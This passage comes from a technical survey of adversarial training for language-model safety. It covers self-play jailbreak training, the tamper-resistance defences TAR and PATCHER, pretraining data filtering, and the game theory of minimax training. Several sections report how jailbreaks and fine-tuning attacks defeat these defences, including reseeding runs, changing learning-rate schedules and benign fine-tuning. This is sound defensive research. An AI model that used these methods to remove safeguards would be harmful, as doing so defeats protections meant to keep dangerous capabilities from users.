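| Original | Wen and colleagues | 44.4 | 63.8 | 43.9 |
| Self-RedTeam | Wen and colleagues | 31.9 | 40.0 | 22.5 |
| MAGIC | Wen and colleagues | 25.3 | 35.6 | 11.3 |

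Neither team tested the other's model, and their results for the original model differ a lot on TAP and GCG. The fairest comparison is on PAIR, where their results for the original model almost match. AdvGame cut PAIR's success rate by 84% and MAGIC cut it by 43%.

GCG still worked on a quarter of requests to AdvGame's defender. Its suffixes are unreadable, while AdvGame's attacker learns to write natural language, and defences often work best against the kinds of attack they were trained on. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and note that a filter can catch text that doesn't look like ordinary language.

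MAGIC also remained vulnerable to some readable attacks. AutoDAN-Turbo, another automated method, succeeded on 54.7% of requests, down from 75.0%. With X-Teaming's conversations, at least one of ten attack strategies succeeded for 85.4% of harmful requests, down from 94.9%.

These failures cast doubt on the conclusion by Wen and colleagues that MAGIC's training gradually reached an equilibrium. They tested attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages. The attacker improved early on, then progressed less easily as the defender adapted. This plateau shows that MAGIC's attacker had stopped finding new ways to break the defender. But at an equilibrium no other attacker would do better, and AutoDAN-Turbo did well.

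### What the better results cost

Self-RedTeam takes little compute. A full run on Qwen2.5-7B took about three hours on four H200 GPUs. Training the same defender on a fixed set of prompts took about two and a half hours.

AdvGame used 16 H200s for up to 48 hours, or 768 GPU-hours, about 64 times the compute of the Self-RedTeam run. It also used a much larger judge, with 32 billion parameters for the Qwen experiments, and changed how the models learn from the judge's decisions. Its advantage over Self-RedTeam therefore can't be credited to the swapped payoffs alone. A version of AdvGame that kept the swapped payoffs and separate networks, but used a learning method closer to Self-RedTeam's, let through 14.9% of HarmBench attacks, compared with 16.8% for Self-RedTeam.

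### Does the attacker need to keep learning?

All three methods are based on the idea that a defender learns more from an opponent that keeps improving. The overall results make the evidence for this look stronger than it is.

Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with a defender trained on fixed prompts, using the same extra loss on ordinary answers for both. On Qwen2.5-7B, WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded 56.6% of the time against the fixed-prompt defender and 48.9% against the self-play defender. On HarmBench the rates were nearly the same, at 15.9% and 16.1%. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. On the other three models, self-play lowered the success rate by 12 to 19 percentage points on WildJailbreak but by only 1.5 to 3.9 points on HarmBench. WildJailbreak also supplied the seeds for training, so that is where one would most expect an improvement.

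In MAGIC, training the attacker alongside the defender made the defender less robust but more helpful. With a frozen attacker, WildJailbreak's attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 12.7% of the time, and the model answered 81.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. With an attacker that kept training, the figures were 19.8% and 94.5%. A plausible explanation is that the attacker kept generating benign prompts that looked suspicious, which taught the defender not to refuse prompts based on appearance alone. In AdvGame, by contrast, the defender was somewhat safer when the attacker kept training.

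The attacker seems to invent new attacks. In one rewrite, MAGIC's attacker asked for a defence of a COVID-19 conspiracy theory, adopting the persona of a conspiracy theorist and translating the whole request into French. Wen and colleagues call such combinations novel. The attacker had learned from examples that each used one technique, so combining two is new, but it is a fairly small step.

### Classifiers as defenders, and attackers as test tools

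The defender can be a separate safety classifier instead of the chatbot itself. DuoGuard, a system by Deng and colleagues, trains an attack generator against such a classifier. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the two improve together through repeated rounds of direct preference optimization. Like Anthropic's classifiers, this classifier can be retrained without changing the chatbot, but it offers no protection once someone runs the chatbot without it.

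A trained attacker is also useful after training ends. Paulus and colleagues had AdvGame's attacker write ten prompts for each HarmBench request, without search or feedback. At least one prompt worked for 55.6% of requests to the original Qwen2.5-7B, which beat PAIR and TAP but not GCG. Against the original Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate was 34.4%, below all three methods. Similarly, OpenAI has used a trained attacker against its browser agent, and Google has used automated attacks against Gemini.

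For that kind of testing, the variety of attacks matters as much as their success rate. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic. A developer who relied on this attacker would have learned mostly about one weakness.

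## Training against an adversary who can change the weights

The attackers in Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame can only write prompts, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also fine-tune it. As *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out, the developer can't deny them access or filter the model's inputs and outputs. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights, which the attacker can edit.

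### A whole training run as one move

Write $a(\theta)$ for the weights that an attack $a$ produces from the released weights $\theta$. The objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\Big[\max_{a\in\mathcal A}H\big(a(\theta)\big)-\lambda B(\theta)\Big],$$

where $H$ is the harm the model does after the attack and $B$ is its benign performance before it. Each attack combines a dataset, an optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), a learning rate (which scales those changes) and a number of steps. Four options for each already make 256 possible runs, and the order of the training examples affects the outcome too. Testing a prompt takes seconds, but testing one of these runs can take hours.

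Changes to the weights have no natural limit like the one on pixel changes. With enough data and computing power, an attacker can teach a model almost anything, so every defence eventually fails. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker won't use a significant fraction of the original pretraining compute, because someone with that much compute could train their own model. This still leaves a huge range of attacks. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to rating a safe. A TL-15 rating means that an expert with a limited set of common tools can't open the safe within 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts.

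### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed a goal that doesn't depend on picking a number of steps. Adapting the released model to a harmful task should be no easier than starting from random weights:

$$\max_{f\in\mathcal F}M\big(f(\theta,D_n)\big)-\max_{f\in\mathcal F}M\big(f(\theta_{\text{rand}},D_n)\big)\le 0.$$

Here $f$ is a fine-tuning procedure, $D_n$ is a set of $n$ training examples, and $M$ is performance on the harmful task. If the attacker reaches 80% accuracy starting from the released model and 60% starting from random weights, using the released model raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points.

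The algorithm uses meta-learning, which trains a model for how it will behave after further training. In an inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on a harmful task. In an outer loop, the algorithm changes the original weights so that the fine-tuned copy does badly on that task while the original still does well on a desired one. It also tunes the attacker's learning rate to make the attack stronger.

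Maximising the harmful loss can produce a yes-or-no classifier that is wrong every time, but anyone can get the right answers from it by swapping the labels. Henderson and colleagues therefore let the simulated attacker rescale the model's outputs, including reversing them, before the algorithm calculates the loss.

They tested this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies with the pronouns replaced by "they". The model had to identify each person's profession but resist learning to identify their gender. The attacker could try 50 combinations of settings and train for up to 1,000 steps. When the inner loop simulated 16 steps of fine-tuning, the attacker did about as well as if it had started from random weights, but the defence had no apparent effect when the inner loop simulated none.

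This was a small demonstration with one harmful task, which the defender knew in advance and had data for. A chatbot developer has to block many tasks, some of which nobody has thought of yet.

### TAR's two loops

Tamirisa and colleagues applied the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). They start by training the model's activations on a hazardous subject towards random vectors, which suppresses its knowledge of that subject. Fine-tuning easily undoes this, so they follow it with 750 outer steps of adversarial training. In each, simulated attackers fine-tune the model for up to 64 steps, and the outer loop then adjusts the original weights to reduce

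$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb E_{a}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

$L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the safeguard survives the attack. $L_{\text{retain}}$ penalises worse predictions and changed activations on ordinary text. Because TAR takes an expectation over the simulated attacks, it trains against their average, whereas the minimax objective is defined by the worst attack.

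To calculate the exact gradient, the trainers would have to work out how a small change in the original weights affects every later step of the attack. With a single weight and plain gradient descent, that gradient is

$$L_{\text{TR}}'(z_T)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}(1-\eta h_t),$$

where $z_T$ is the weight after $T$ attack steps, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $h_t$ is the curvature of the attacker's loss at step $t$. With billions of weights, each $h_t$ becomes a matrix with billions of rows. TAR therefore uses a first-order shortcut, which treats the change made by the attack as a constant. It calculates the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, as if the product were 1.

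If $\eta h_t$ is 0.01 throughout, the product is 0.53 after 64 steps, so the shortcut makes the gradient about twice as large as it should be. After 300 steps, the gradient is 20 times as large as it should be. Trainers could correct for a single factor by changing the step size, but in a real network different directions shrink by different amounts, so the shortcut can also make the gradient point in the wrong direction.

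TAR also reduces computation by using each simulated attack several times. A 64-step run passes through the weights that shorter runs would have produced, so TAR calculates its loss at intervals, for example every four steps.

### Why TAR maximises entropy

The obvious choice for $L_{\text{TR}}$ is the attacker's cross-entropy with its sign flipped, which Henderson and colleagues used. Minimizing this loss is risky because it has no lower bound. Tamirisa and colleagues also found a problem specific to fine-tuning attacks: the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps, but the loss quickly came back down.

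Averaging the attacker's loss over steps can reward an early spike. A loss of 640 at one of 64 steps and zero at the rest has the same average as a loss of 10 at every step, but only the second would stop the attacker. Tamirisa and colleagues saw the early spike even with a cap on the loss.

They got better results by maximising entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

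$$-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v).$$

Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, and its maximum is the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a four-word vocabulary, that is $\log 4$, or 1.39. Once the model reaches the maximum at one step, it can improve the objective only by raising entropy at other steps. In training, entropy eventually stayed high along the attacker's whole path. In one 1,000-step test, the attacker's cross-entropy never fell below 7, while a model with an older safeguard lost its protection in under 20 steps.

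### TAR's original results

The main test was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Random guessing scores 25%. On biology, the original model scored 70.5%. TAR lowered this to 28.1%, and the average after 26 different fine-tuning attacks was 35.2%. The four other defences averaged between 61% and 66% after the same attacks. Results for chemistry and cybersecurity were similar, with TAR averaging 27.1% and 28.6% respectively.

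TAR lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three versions. It was much less effective at protecting refusals, for which it used the DPO loss instead of entropy. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary model. TAR also reduced the model's score for conversation on MT-Bench from 8.1 to 6.3.

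One of the paper's experiments showed how much TAR depended on the attacks in its inner loop. An attack that fine-tuned on harmless text before hazardous text raised the biology score to 58.7% when training hadn't included anything like it. Adding a 64-step version of the attack to the inner loop lowered the score to 29.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses, but developers can patch only those they find before release.

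### Rerunning the same attacks

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues tested the released biology model by repeating three of the original attacks five times each with different random seeds, which determine choices such as the order of the training examples. Each attack's best run raised the WMDP score above 60%. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third succeeded only partly.

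Its figures were within the range Qi and colleagues found, but they were not the worst possible results. An attacker can keep trying, and if each independent run has a one-in-five chance of success, ten runs have an 89% chance of at least one success.

Tamirisa and colleagues later traced part of the discrepancy to a standard data-loading tool that had overridden their chosen seeds, so their tests used only data orders that had also occurred in training. After correcting this, they found that robustness varied at 1,000 steps but held up at 500 against nearly all their attacks. In their revised paper, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps.

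Qi and colleagues also looked at why TAR worked when it did. Some attacks began with extremely large gradients, which may have damaged the model before it could relearn anything. A learning-rate schedule that started more gently avoided the damage and reliably recovered most of the lost accuracy. TAR's success may therefore have depended on instability in the attacker's training, which a competent attacker would try to fix anyway.

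TAR had not removed the hazardous knowledge either. Fine-tuning only on the text on which TAR was supposed to preserve performance also restored much of the model's WMDP score. The first released model scored above 45% without any fine-tuning when the researchers put the questions in a chat format and read its full answers. A revised model fixed this but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

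The other defence they examined, *Representation Noising* (2024), had similar problems. Its creators had acknowledged that it was very sensitive to the random seed, and Qi and colleagues largely reversed it with just 100 harmless examples. Undefended models also vary with the seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same harmless fine-tuning gave a small Llama model a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

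Qi and colleagues also object to reporting an average over attacks. Suppose 25 attacks leave a model at 28% on WMDP and one more raises it to 65%. The average is 29%, which looks like a success, but an attacker needs only the one that works. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a defence covers and then search that range thoroughly. Even limited protection can be useful, for example if it stops harmless fine-tuning from accidentally removing a safeguard.

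### PATCHER: reusing a long attack

TAR's 64-step attacks are short compared with what an attacker can do, but running a new, longer attack for every update takes a lot of compute. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which saves the result of a long attack and reuses it many times. Each of its 15 rounds works as follows.

1. A simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps.
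2. The algorithm subtracts the original weights from the attacked ones. The difference, $\delta$, is the "attack vector".
3. For the next 1,000 steps, the algorithm trains the original model to give safe answers both with and without $\delta$ added to its weights.

The defender's loss in the third step is

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta),$$

where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the cross-entropy on safe answers to harmful requests and $\alpha$ is usually 0.5. During these steps, $\delta$ stays fixed while $\theta$ changes.

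The whole process takes 4,500 attack steps and 15,000 defence steps. Running a new 300-step attack for each defence step would take 4.5 million attack steps. PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety tuning, or 1.55 times as long when the attack and defence ran in parallel on separate GPUs.

PATCHER's loss can't fall below zero, unlike a sign-flipped loss. It trains the model to keep giving safe answers when attacked, and has no term that penalizes harmful text. Even so, during simulated attacks, the loss on harmful answers stayed higher than for a model with ordinary safety tuning. The game is general-sum because the attacker tries to make harmful answers likely while the defender tries to keep safe answers likely.

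### What the gradient theorem says

PATCHER uses the same first-order shortcut as TAR. Its creators analyse the relative error $\sigma$, which is the size of the difference between the shortcut gradient and the exact one, divided by the size of the exact one. If $\sigma$ is below 1, a small enough training step is guaranteed to improve the model's loss after the attack. For a simulated attack of $T_{\text{train}}$ steps and a real one of $T_{\text{test}}$ steps, at least as long, they prove that

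$$\sigma\le\eta\big[M_-T_{\text{test}}+M_+G(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big]+O(\eta^2).$$

$M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how quickly the gradients of the attacker's and defender's losses can change, and $G$ limits how large the attacker's gradient can be relative to the defender's. The part containing $T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}}$ shrinks as the simulated attack gets longer and disappears when it is as long as the test attack, which is the argument for simulating long attacks.

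The other part, $\eta M_-T_{\text{test}}$, comes from the shortcut itself, and longer simulated attacks don't reduce it. The main test used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and 2,000 steps, so this part is below 1 only if $M_-$ is below 50. The paper doesn't estimate $M_-$. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent and the same harmful data in training and testing. The experiments used different data for training and testing, and they used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's changes. The theorem gives a reason to expect longer simulations to help, but it doesn't guarantee that PATCHER will resist any particular attack.

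A second result covers the reuse of $\delta$. If the simulated and real attacks both last $T$ steps, using the same vector for $k$ defence steps adds about

$$\eta^2M_-M_+Tk$$

to the bound. Because $\eta$ is squared, this is small for short periods of reuse, but it grows with $k$. The experiments fit that pattern. After fine-tuning, attacks succeeded on 8.8% of requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, when PATCHER reused each vector for 200 steps, 11.0% for 500 steps and 18.2% for 1,000.

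Simulating longer attacks during training also helped. Simulating 50 steps gave little protection and 300 steps gave much more, but the gains then levelled off.

### Attacks that PATCHER had not simulated

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. PATCHER's simulated attacks used harmful answers from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. The test attacks mixed 200 harmful examples with 800 mathematics problems. The harmful examples came from unused BeaverTails data or from two other datasets. The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench after each test attack, in percent. Vaccine and Booster are earlier defences that simulate much smaller disturbances.

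| Defence | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Toxic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety tuning | 56.0 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
| Vaccine | 72.6 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 68.2 | 77.7 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 92.1 | 97.0 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 37.1 | 71.4 |

Compared with ordinary safety tuning, PATCHER cut the attack success rate by 67.5% when the attack used BeaverTails, by 47% with PKU-SafeRLHF, and by only 6% with Toxic-DPO. Toxic-DPO was the most damaging dataset for every defence, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain all of the 71.4%. But the shrinking advantage suggests that PATCHER mainly learned to resist the weight changes that BeaverTails produces. When Toxic-DPO attacks were tested on two other sets of harmful requests, PATCHER's advantage was larger, cutting the success rate from 71.1% to 57.3% and from 25.2% to 15.7%.

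Other settings mattered as much as the data. With BeaverTails and the default settings, attacks on PATCHER had an average success rate of about 21% over the three sets of requests. A higher learning rate raised this to 64%, and a different optimiser raised it to 45%. PATCHER was still safer than ordinary tuning, which had rates of 80% and 56% in the same two cases. But in one test where the attacker used a different loss, the ordinary model was safer, at 21% compared with PATCHER's 28%. The researchers suggest simulating more kinds of attack, as TAR does, which would fill in gaps they already know about.

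TAR's 91.2% probably understates what the method can do, since a working defence shouldn't leave a model much less safe than ordinary tuning does. To keep training compute comparable, the PATCHER paper ran TAR for 250 outer steps, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues used 750 for hazardous knowledge and 100 for refusals. It also set the weight $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ to 4.0, although the TAR paper reports 0.1 for refusals. On Llama-3-8B, it tested a TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues had released. That model's AdvBench rate was 80.8%, compared with 90.7% for ordinary tuning and 56.4% for PATCHER.

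The comparison with ordinary tuning also depends heavily on the judge model, which is Qwen3-Max in the table. With four other judges, ordinary tuning's AdvBench rate after the BeaverTails attack was 20–31% instead of 56%, while PATCHER's stayed between 14% and 22%. Averaged over all three sets of requests, PATCHER's improvement was 59% with Qwen3-Max but only 22–27% with the others. PATCHER did better than ordinary tuning with every judge, but probably by much less than the headline result implies.

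PATCHER also gave some protection against adversarial prompts, which its training never simulated. When the attacker did no fine-tuning, GCG succeeded on 15.0% of requests to the PATCHER model, compared with 53.5% after ordinary tuning and 47.0% after latent adversarial training. PAIR still succeeded on 53.5% of requests to the PATCHER model. The model could still learn mathematics from fine-tuning, but the paper's tests of usefulness don't measure needless refusals.

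### Attacks without fine-tuning

An attacker with the weights may not need to train the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that safeguards against fine-tuning remain vulnerable to methods that take less compute and need no gradients, because the harmful knowledge is still in the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test, since someone running a model on their own computer can alter its prompts or internal activations directly. TAR and PATCHER do not simulate these attacks.

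Fine-tuning is also getting easier to attempt. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that when AI can help attackers with the engineering, tamper resistance is mostly a matter of how much it increases the resources they need. Trying several seeds or learning rates, for example, is routine and easy to automate.

### Leaving the knowledge out

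Developers can avoid this game, at least for dangerous knowledge, by never teaching the model that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The defender doesn't simulate an attacker, so the model has no practice attacks to overfit to.

The filter works in two stages. A keyword search passes any document containing fewer than two terms from a list, which clears more than 90% of documents. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those it classifies as hazardous. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search flagged, about 8% of the pretraining set.

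The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On hazardous biology, they scored no better than chance when the researchers scored each answer separately, so that the model couldn't compare the options. (On the ordinary multiple-choice version, always picking the longest answer scores 46%.) The filtered models also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, which was the most the researchers tried and more than ten times what the existing defences in their comparison could withstand.

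Those defences included circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activations when it processes harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of the comparison because it was expensive and delicate to train, and because earlier studies had found that it struggled against fine-tuning and damaged general abilities.

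An attacker can try to recover knowledge that is still in a model trained with TAR. With a filtered model, the attacker has to find the missing material and teach it to the model. That is close to what Henderson and colleagues wanted, although 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train these models, and a well-resourced attacker could use far more.

A filtered model can also use hazardous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage in the prompt. They point out that an attacker who can find the passage could read it without the model. This is reassuring if the danger comes from a single fact, but less so if the attacker needs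 help understanding or combining several sources.

They also tried adding false information about hazardous biology to the training data, hoping to make the model harder to retrain. This brought no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the model's scores on the hazardous questions.

Developers have to decide what to filter before pretraining, so the method can't protect models that already exist. Filtering also makes the dual-use problem especially lasting, because a vaccine researcher who needs the missing biology can't get it from the model by proving who they are. The method works only for harms that depend on specialised knowledge. A model can write a threatening message without rare facts, and removing every text that could teach it to do so would also remove much of what it learns from to write ordinary messages.

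## Why the training is unstable and what steadies it

Filtering the pretraining data avoids the minimax game. Methods that keep the game have to get two learners to settle while each keeps changing the problem the other is trying to solve. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) describes training on such problems as commonly unstable, oscillating or diverging. Ordinary loss minimisation usually ends up near a local minimum, but even a minimax game with just two numbers can be unstable.

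### Two players going in circles

Let $f(x,y)=xy$. The defender chooses $x$ to make $f$ small, and the attacker chooses $y$ to make it large. The solution is $(0,0)$, where neither player can change the product alone. The slope of $f$ is $y$ in the $x$ direction and $x$ in the $y$ direction, so if both players take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at once, they move to

$$x'=x-\eta y,\qquad y'=y+\eta x.$$

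From $(1,1)$ with $\eta=0.1$, they go to $(0.9,\,1.1)$ and then to $(0.79,\,1.19)$. Their squared distance from the solution becomes

$$(x-\eta y)^2+(y+\eta x)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

The cross terms cancel because every step is at right angles to the line from the solution to the players' position. Each step therefore follows a tangent to a circle around the solution and ends slightly outside that circle. This multiplies the players' distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 1.005. After 1,000 steps they have circled the solution nearly 16 times and are about 145 times farther from it than when they started.

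Smaller steps slow this down but don't reverse it. With $\eta=0.01$, the players need 10,000 steps to circle the same number of times, and the distance still grows by a factor of 1.65. Changing the update rule helps more.

| Method, with η = 0.1 | Distance after 1,000 steps (1.41 at the start) |
|---|---|
| Both players move at once | 205 |
| Players take turns | Between 1.35 and 1.41 |
| Players take turns, then average all their positions | About 0.03 at most |
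| Extra-gradient steps | 0.01 |

When the players take turns, the attacker responds to the defender's new $x$. The quantity $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ then stays constant, so the players move around a closed loop. This holds only if the turns are short. If each player takes more than 20 steps of 0.1 before handing over, each turn amounts to a single step larger than 2, and the distance from the equilibrium again grows without limit.

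Averaging works because positions on opposite sides of the loop cancel out, but it fails when the spiral grows quickly. The average of the 1,000 positions from simultaneous steps is about 2 away from the solution, farther than the starting point.

In the extra-gradient method, both players take a trial step, calculate the gradients there, then return to where they were and take the real step using those gradients. Each player therefore responds to where the other is about to be. From $(1,1)$, the trial step leads to $(0.9,\,1.1)$ and the real one to $(0.89,\,1.09)$. Each step multiplies the squared distance by 0.9901 but needs twice as many gradient calculations. AdvGame uses a related method that takes less computation. The defender writes two replies to each attack, and the judge scores the attacker against the better one, which stands in for a slightly improved defender. Paulus and colleagues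 found that this produced a slightly better defender.

### What the minimax theorem requires

John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928. Under certain conditions, the players' order of moves doesn't matter and a stable pair of strategies exists. The payoffs must be exact opposites, and each player must choose from a closed, bounded, convex set. The function must also be convex in the defender's choice (shaped like a bowl, or flat) and concave in the attacker's (shaped like a dome, or flat). The function $xy$ barely meets these conditions, even with the range of $x$ and $y$ limited, because it is a straight line in each direction. A solution exists, but there is no curvature to draw the players towards it.

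Daskalakis and colleagues give a simple function, $(x-y)^2$, for which no pair of choices is stable. The defender picks $x$ to minimize it and the attacker picks $y$ to maximize it, both between 0 and 1. If the defender commits first, its best choice is $x=0.5$, and the attacker picks 0 or 1 and scores 0.25. If the attacker commits first, the defender copies the attacker's number and the score is 0. Whatever pair they choose, one player can always do better by changing its number.

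The theorem would apply to language models in a zero-sum game if each player could set the probability of every possible text directly, because the expected payoff would be linear in each player's probabilities. Training changes weights instead, and the loss is not convex in the weights. For example, swapping two internal units of a trained network, along with their connections, gives a different setting of the weights with the same output and the same low loss. Convexity would require the setting halfway between the two to be at least as good, but it is usually worse. Many of the training methods described earlier, including AdvGame and PATCHER, also don't have exactly opposed payoffs.

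### Solutions that gradient steps miss

In *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) study a more modest target called a local minimax point. At such a point, the attacker can't gain from a small change, and the defender can't gain from a small change once the attacker makes a small change in reply. They prove that some games have no such point, and that the best overall solution may not be a local minimax point.

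Their example amounts to $f(x,y)=0.2xy-\cos y$, with $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ and $y$ between $-2\pi$ and $2\pi$. The defender's best choice is $x=0$, where the two worst attacks, $y=\pi$ and $y=-\pi$, both score 1. At $x=0.1$ the first attack scores 1.06, and at $x=-0.1$ the second one does. The slope in $x$ is $0.2y$, which is about 0.63 for the first attack and $-0.63$ for the second. A defender that trains on only one of the attacks moves away from $x=0$ and makes the other attack stronger. If it trains on both together, the slopes cancel and it stays at $x=0$.

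Jin and colleagues also give a condition that rules out this problem. Roughly, any attack that a local search can't improve must be as strong as the strongest attack. Prompt attacks are far from meeting this condition. A search for suffixes can reach a point where it finds no improvement, even though rephrasing the request in the past tense still works. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2020), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, found that gradient methods can converge to minimax points in well-behaved cases but often fail in general.

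Daskalakis and colleagues asked how hard it is to find even an approximate local solution, where neither player can improve by more than $\varepsilon$ with a small move. Such a point always exists if the moves are small enough, but they proved that finding it is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. Its best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium. The paper also shows that an algorithm that can only query the function's value and slope at chosen points may need exponentially many queries. For minimisation, the number of queries grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$.

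Their proof didn't directly apply to adversarial training because it required coupled constraints, where one player's position limits the positions available to the other. A model's weights don't limit which prompts an attacker can type. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) simplified the proof and extended it to bilinear functions, the family that includes $xy$, but still required coupled constraints.

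Three results in 2026 removed that limitation. In February, *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proved PPAD-hardness when each player chooses freely within its own range. Earlier hardness proofs for general games made one player imitate the other. That method fails when payoffs are opposed, because the imitated player gains by moving away, as in $(x-y)^2$. The new proof avoids this problem by combining two hard problems so that any solution of the game would solve at least one of them.

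*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, May 2026) showed that the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables, even for an algorithm that does unlimited computation between queries. The result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, October 2026) found that the problem is hard even when each player controls only one number. Any deterministic method then needs at least on the order of $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ queries to reach error $\varepsilon$, so 100 times the accuracy takes at least 10 times as many queries. That is far milder than exponential growth, but it rules out the very fast methods researchers had hoped might exist for such a small problem.

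All of these theorems concern functions that mathematicians built to be hard. Finding the lowest possible loss of a neural network is also hard in the worst case, yet ordinary training works well. But in ordinary training the loss tends to fall, which shows that the process isn't going in circles. Bernasconi and Castiglioni conclude that simultaneous descent and ascent generally has no quantity that shows this, so a fall in the defender's loss may be either progress or part of a cycle.

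The problem is easier when the function is concave in the attacker's choice. Bernasconi and colleagues note that the number of queries needed to find a suitable local solution then grows only polynomially. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the inner problem, where many of the practical failures with language models also begin.

### Attackers that find too little

Training can look finished when the attacker is bad at finding attacks that work. Liu and colleagues' training curves for Self-RedTeam show the defender's share of harmless replies settling near 100% against the attacker it trained with. But WildJailbreak's ready-made attacks worked on 48.9% of requests to the Qwen2.5-7B version.

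A weak attacker can also make the defender refuse too much. AdvGame's Llama defender refused far more of WildJailbreak's benign prompts than its Qwen defender did. Paulus and colleagues think this happened because the Llama attacker covered too few of the harmless prompts that look suspicious. They didn't test that explanation, and the two versions also used different judges.

MAGIC's ablations fit the same explanation. When Wen and colleagues used an ordinary model as the attacker, with no dedicated attack training, the defender answered 87.6% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts, compared with 96.8% under the full method. WildJailbreak's harmful prompts also succeeded less often, 8.0% of the time compared with 19.8% under the full method. The defender seems to have learned to refuse any prompt that looked odd.

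Even a strong attacker may settle on a few tactics. Liu and colleagues trained one attacker against a frozen defender and another through self-play, then had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each into 35 tactics. They measured the spread with the entropy $H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of attacks using tactic $i$, and used $2^H$ as the effective number of tactics, which would be 4 for an attacker that used four tactics equally.

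| | Trained against a frozen defender | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common tactic | 86.3% | 29.8% |
| Entropy | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Effective number of tactics | 1.9 | 4.6 |

The attacker facing a frozen defender wrapped the request in a detailed story in 214 of 248 attacks. A frozen defender's weakest spot stays the same, so an attacker that maximises its average score gains nothing by trying other tactics. This attacker also kept the original meaning of the request only about 60% of the time, so some of its wins came from changing what was asked.

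The difference in tactics is large, but the evidence that self-play attacks are new is weaker. Liu and colleagues point to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, which was 24.7 for self-play attacks and 8.6 for a comparison set. The main text says the comparison set came from the attacker trained against the frozen defender, but the appendix says it came from the untrained base model. If the appendix is right, we would expect a gap anyway, because a model usually predicts its own writing well.

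It is also unclear whether varied attacks make the defender robust. Self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks of all, but on Qwen2.5-3B it produced a more robust defender than self-play with reasoning. WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded 31.6% of the time against the defender trained without reasoning, compared with 51.0% against the one trained with it. Neither run included the extra training on ordinary answers. The defender trained without reasoning also refused more benign prompts, which may partly explain the difference.

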